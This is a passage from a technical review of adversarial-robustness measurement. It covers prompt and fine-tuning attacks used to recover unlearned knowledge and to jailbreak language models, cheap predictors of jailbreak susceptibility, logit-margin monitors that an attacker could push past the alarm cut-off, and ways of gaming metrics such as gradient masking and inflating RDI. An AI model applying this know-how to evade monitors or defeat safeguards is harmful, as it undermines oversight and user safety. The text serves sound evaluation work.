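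The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute ran private attacks that most of the authors could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Prompt attacks can only underestimate the worst case, and fine-tuning usually overestimated what prompts could achieve, so together they give a rough range. The upper end is based on results from these models rather than a proof, and it was too low for five of them.

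That upper end can also be far too high. These are accuracies for the best version from three of the methods, where guessing would give about 25%:

| Removal method | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 29% | 36% |
| ELM | 38% | 71% |

The first two models are almost equally resistant to prompts, but their scores under tampering differ by 30 points. Across the best versions from all eight methods, Kendall's τ between the two columns is −0.18. The most damaging tampering attack is therefore useful as a conservative bound, but it does not rank these models by their resistance to prompts.

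Milder tampering was a better predictor. Success rates for pruning (deleting some of the weights), fine-tuning on harmless text and attacks on the activations all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated with the institute's private attacks, though less strongly. Che and colleagues then predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from the results of four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The 65 models are not fully independent, since they share one base model and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs.

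The evidence for jailbreaks is more limited. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of the same Llama model with different refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but they found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. Tampering did correlate well with a private multi-turn attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since built *TamperBench*, a standard set of tampering tests, and run it on 21 open models. It would be a good starting point for a larger study. These tests require modifying the model, so outsiders usually cannot run them on closed models.

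### Scores without attacks

Some researchers have looked for signals inside the model. Text has no natural distance, but a language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and embeddings do have distances between them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, use the size of the gradient of an attack's objective at a point in this space:

sensitivity = ε · ‖∇L‖

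where L is the objective and ε is the search radius. When they made small changes around points with high sensitivity, the judge's verdict flipped between safe and unsafe more often than around stable points, at every radius they tested.

Wu and colleagues use gradients, as CLEVER does, but do not convert them into a safe distance. They state that the gradient measures local sensitivity and does not establish how close the model is to a safety boundary. They also use it to guide an attack, so in their work it is not a score that is independent of attacks. Anyone who turned it into one would have to check it for gradient masking.

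*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks how the uncertainty of a model's predictions changes from layer to layer. This trend separated harmful from harmless requests on three models. Given one request of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 78% of the time. That could help detect attacks, but a model could reliably recognise harmful requests and still fail to refuse them.

A third method comes closer to a score for whole models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a new model's attack success rate from its similarity to models that somebody has already attacked:

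1. Send all the models the same questions and convert each response into an embedding.
2. Measure how far apart two models' responses are on average, and place the models on a map that preserves these distances.
3. Predict the new model's success rate from those of its neighbours on the map.

They tested this on 79 models, repeatedly using 50 to predict the other 29. Harmless questions worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so there is no need to attack the new model. The predictions were usually better than using the average for each model's developer, which suggests that the map reflects more than who made a model.

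However, the best results used attacks. With 50 harmful and harmless prompts drawn at random, the map alone scored 0.87 at finding the most vulnerable quarter of models (guessing scores about 0.25 and perfect detection scores 1). Adding the attack success rate measured directly on those 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94, and this direct measurement had 84% of the weight in the combined prediction. The map was most useful with five prompts or fewer, when a direct measurement is very noisy.

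Errors in the attacks and judges that produced the training data also carry over to the method's predictions. All of the attack prompts came from one collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the map can predict success for a different kind of attack. A simple planted case would be a model fine-tuned to stop refusing, like the one Che and colleagues included among their nine models. Its answers to harmless questions may be almost the same as the original model's, and a map built from harmless questions would then place the two models close together and predict similar attack success rates for both.

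## Choosing a measure and reporting it

The measures described so far fall into four groups, and a good score from each supports a different claim:

| | Attack ensemble | Proved bound | Estimated bound, such as CLEVER | Indirect signal, such as logit margins or RDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of error | Never below true robustness | Never above true robustness | Unknown, often too high | Unknown |
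| Cost per input | Hundreds to thousands of passes | One pass for some purpose-built networks, thousands for smoothing, minutes or more for a verifier | About 50,000 to 500,000 gradients per wrong class | Usually one pass |
| Access needed | Weights, or only outputs for some attacks | Weights, or only outputs for smoothing | Gradients | Logits or internal features |
| Scale reached | Largest current models | ImageNet for smoothing and purpose-built networks, smaller networks for most verifiers | ImageNet | ImageNet, with early work on language models |
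| Under gradient masking | Too high unless a gradient-free or adaptive attack succeeds | Still valid | Often far too high | Not inflated, if the calculation uses no gradients |
| Strongest claim | "At most 57% of these inputs are robust" | "At least 40% of these inputs are robust" | "Sampling found no slope steep enough to allow an attack" | "This model scores like models that resisted our attacks" |

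The direction of error given in the first column doesn't apply when a language model judges the responses, because the judge can err in either direction. Purpose-built networks and smoothing can't be used to measure an existing model unmodified.

### Combining a proof with attacks

Suppose a verifier certifies 40% of the test inputs and 57% survive an attack ensemble. True robust accuracy on these inputs is then between 40% and 57%. The model misclassifies the other 43%, either before or after an attack, and the 17% that survive the attacks but are not certified remain undecided.

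A second model has 45% certified accuracy and 52% accuracy under attack. Its interval lies inside the first model's, so either could be the more robust. The first model could be up to 12 points better or worse than the second, so the intervals' shared midpoint of 48.5% does not mean the models are tied. To rank them, the evaluator has to tighten the bounds until one model's upper bound is below the other's lower bound. This requires the bounds to move by more than 12 points in total, whichever model is better.

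Only work on the undecided inputs can narrow an interval. The first model has 170 of these out of 1,000, and longer attacks on the other 830 would not change its interval. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using logit margins to choose which inputs should get formal verification or a more thorough attack. One could start by attacking the undecided inputs with the smallest margins and trying to certify those with the largest.

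Both bounds must be for the same classifier, inputs, norm and budget. A common mistake would be to take certified accuracy from a smoothed classifier and accuracy under attack from the original network. An estimated bound such as CLEVER cannot replace certified accuracy.

The interval of 40% to 57% applies only to the inputs tested. For a claim about other inputs of the same kind, each end needs a margin for sampling error. The margin widens the interval to about 37–60% with 1,000 test inputs and about 39–58% with 10,000.

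### Screening with a cheap signal

A signal that takes little compute can reduce the number of attacks an evaluator has to run. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 inputs correctly and an attacker could break 4,000 of them. The evaluator attacks only the inputs whose logit margin is below some cut-off, and these include 95% of the breakable inputs.

The saving depends on how many robust inputs the screen also flags. The table uses roughly the lowest and highest false-alarm rates that Ngnawé and colleagues found at this detection rate:

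| | 13% false alarms | 83% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs to attack | 4,580 | 8,780 |
| Inputs passed without an attack | 5,420 | 1,220 |
| Breakable inputs among those passed | 200 (3.7%) | 200 (16%) |

In general, if a share v of inputs is breakable, and the screen flags a share s of the breakable inputs and f of the robust ones, the share of passed inputs that is breakable is

v(1 − s) / (v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 − f))

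A poor screen therefore saves little work, and passing it is weaker evidence that an input is robust. For the two models whose logit margins ranked inputs poorly, the small network trained on attack distances cut false alarms to 51% and 33%, so many robust inputs still have to be attacked.

The attacks in the second stage also miss some inputs. If they would miss 10% of all breakable inputs, the two stages together miss between 10% and 15%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Unlike in an attack ensemble, more overlap lowers the total here, because an input that both stages miss counts only once.

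If the evaluator counts every passed input as robust, the final figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, though a looser one. Attacking a random sample of the passed inputs shows how much looser the bound is. In the example with 13% false alarms, a sample of 300 would contain about 11 breakable inputs.

Screening models works similarly. Suppose a developer ranks 100 models by a score that takes little compute, then attacks only the top 20. If the score and true robustness both follow normal distributions and have a Kendall's τ of 0.6, the most robust model is among those 20 about 96% of the time. With a τ of 0.2, this falls to about 47%.

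Models with wrongly high scores are especially likely to reach a shortlist. If ten of the 100 models have a flaw that pushes them to the top, they take up half of the 20 places. The attacks should expose the flawed models, but nobody will attack the good models they displaced, so it is worth attacking a few rejected models as well.

### Four decisions

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, also starts from the decision. It proposes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

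A developer comparing training runs may have hundreds of versions of one model to evaluate, so the compute each evaluation takes matters most. A short, fixed set of attacks on the same 1,000 inputs is a reasonable default. An indirect signal can replace the attacks if the developer has checked it on models trained in the same way. The developer has reason to check it again after changing the training method, since estimates of robust accuracy from logit margins were close on most models but inaccurate on two. The final candidates need testing against the full attack panel.

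Indirect signals have the weakest support when models differ in architecture and training, as published models do. A ranking of published models should therefore use the worst result for each input across a standard attack ensemble and any adaptive attack that did better than the ensemble. Models too close to separate should share a rank.

It is not obvious how similar the attacks on different models should be. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that the rules for scoring outputs should always be the same, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do. Applied to robustness, this means using the same budget, inputs and definition of success for every model, while adapting the attacks to each model and spending similar effort on each.

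**Approving a deployment.** Suppose the requirement is 50% robust accuracy. An attack that lowers accuracy to 47% is enough to refuse approval, and a certified accuracy of 52% shows that the model meets the requirement. Accuracy of 57% under attack is inconclusive, because a stronger attack might lower it below 50%. Since few large models have useful certificates, most approvals will rest on attacks that failed to push accuracy below the requirement. The approver should then ask for adaptive attacks on the whole system, including any filters around the model, and limit the remaining risk in other ways.

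**Monitoring single inputs.** A monitor has to score each input as it arrives, and the input may already be an adversarial example. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the adversarial examples in their study had very small logit margins. On one CIFAR-10 model, 99% had a margin of about 0.06 or less, far below the alarm cut-off of 11.04. The margins are this small because the attack searches for the nearest point where the answer changes, and the margin there is close to zero by definition. This limits how reassuring the result is, since an attacker who knows about the monitor could keep going until the margin is above the cut-off. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such inputs to future research.

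A certificate avoids this problem. Suppose the model provably gives the same answer for every input within ε of the one it received. If the attacker moved the original input by at most ε, the original is also in that region, so the attack did not change the answer, although the model may have been wrong about the original too.

### What happens when developers train against the metric

A score can correlate with robustness across existing models because the same features of training tend to raise both. But once developers train a model to raise the score directly, the score can rise while the model stays just as fragile.

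This has happened with attack-based scores. The CIFAR-10 model that Gomes trained on one-step adversarial examples resisted that attack but not PGD. MetaSecAlign, a language-model defence trained on known attacks, resisted a fixed set of attacks but not an adaptive attack. The two models with unreliable logit margins are weaker evidence, because their training aimed to enlarge the input margin, not the logit margin.

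In the conclusion of *RDI*, Song and colleagues suggest building their index into training to make models more robust without the heavy computation of adversarial training. RDI is quick enough to compute during training, but a simple construction shows how training could raise it without improving robustness.

RDI rises when W, the spread of images around their class centres, shrinks relative to B, the spread of the centres themselves. In most classifiers the last layer is linear, so the feature vectors that lead to a given class form a convex region, and the centre of the class lies inside it. An extra step before the last layer could move every feature vector 90% of the way towards the centre of its predicted class. Each vector would stay inside its region, so the model's answer would not change on any input, and neither would any minimum distortion. But W would fall to a tenth of its old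 value. If W was 2 and B was 5, RDI would rise from 0.6 to 0.96.

Moving the vectors all the way to the centre raises RDI to its maximum of 1. The features are then constant within each region, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails. An evaluator who checked the new score against PGD would find that the two agreed.

Training might not produce this shortcut, but RDI doesn't penalise it, and neural collapse already pushes long training runs towards it. Before anyone relies on RDI in training, they should train models with it and test them with attacks that don't use gradients.

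Training against a score does not always make it unreliable. The model by Mądry and colleagues was trained against PGD, yet it kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is probably because a many-step attack is harder to weaken than a single-step one, so real robustness was the easier way to improve the score. Proved bounds such as certified accuracy are safer still. Certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound even when developers train for it, although a higher value may only mean that the network has become easier to verify.

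Evaluators should test a model with measures that played no part in its training. Choosing the best of 50 saved versions by their score on a measure is also a mild form of training against that measure, so the chosen version needs a test that wasn't used to select it. NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine their procedure between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can score easily.

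### What to report

The example entries here describe the first model above:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Estimand | Share of CIFAR-10 test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the permitted change |
| Threat model | Any wrong answer counts; L∞ changes up to 8/255; the attacker has the weights and unlimited attempts |
| Attack panel | AutoAttack, one label-only attack, transfer from an undefended copy and one adaptive attack, with software versions and the results of checks on each |
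| Compute | Passes per image for each attack, and the verifier's time limit |
| Aggregation | An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it |
| Uncertainty | 40% to 57% on the 1,000 images tested; 37% to 60% for images of the same kind |
| Known failures | 170 undecided images, and any kinds of model on which the measure has failed |

Authors should also publish the result of every attack on every input, so that others can add an attack later without rerunning the rest. For a new metric, they should also report the validation results, including the agreement within each group of models and which group had the lowest agreement.

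Recent official guidance supports the general items on this list. NAAIMES tells evaluators to state why they are testing, define precisely what they are measuring, justify the link between the two and discuss the limitations. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The draft guidelines that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* have a separate part on analysing and reporting results. In a companion report on statistics, NIST used data from 22 language models to show that a more detailed statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

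The guidance helps much less with attacks. NAAIMES excludes red-team testing, and NIST's draft covers automated benchmarks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST has urged developers to test how well new defences would withstand unforeseen attacks, but finds that the difficulty of doing so makes evaluations less rigorous. For AI agents, a draft that NIST (2026) released in November classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evaluators could use its terms to write the threat model.

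### When to validate again

A validation result applies to the models and attacks in the test, so certain events should prompt a new one:

- **A new kind of model or training.** Repeat the comparison with attacks on several models of that kind.
- **Training or selection against the metric.** Treat the old validation as void for those models, and test them with attacks that nobody used in development.
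- **A successful attack on inputs that the metric rated as safe.** Add the attack to the panel and rerun it on all the models, since the old rankings may change.
- **A new threat model.** A different norm, budget or number of attempts changes the estimand.
- **A change to the measuring tools.** New software, numerical precision or, for language models, a new judge can move the score while the model stays the same.
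- **Scores that bunch together.** If nearly every model scores close to the maximum, the metric can no longer separate them.

Some of these events are easy to miss, particularly an attack published in another field, so the report should also give a date for the next check. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems' security, and a fixed review date is a modest version of that policy.
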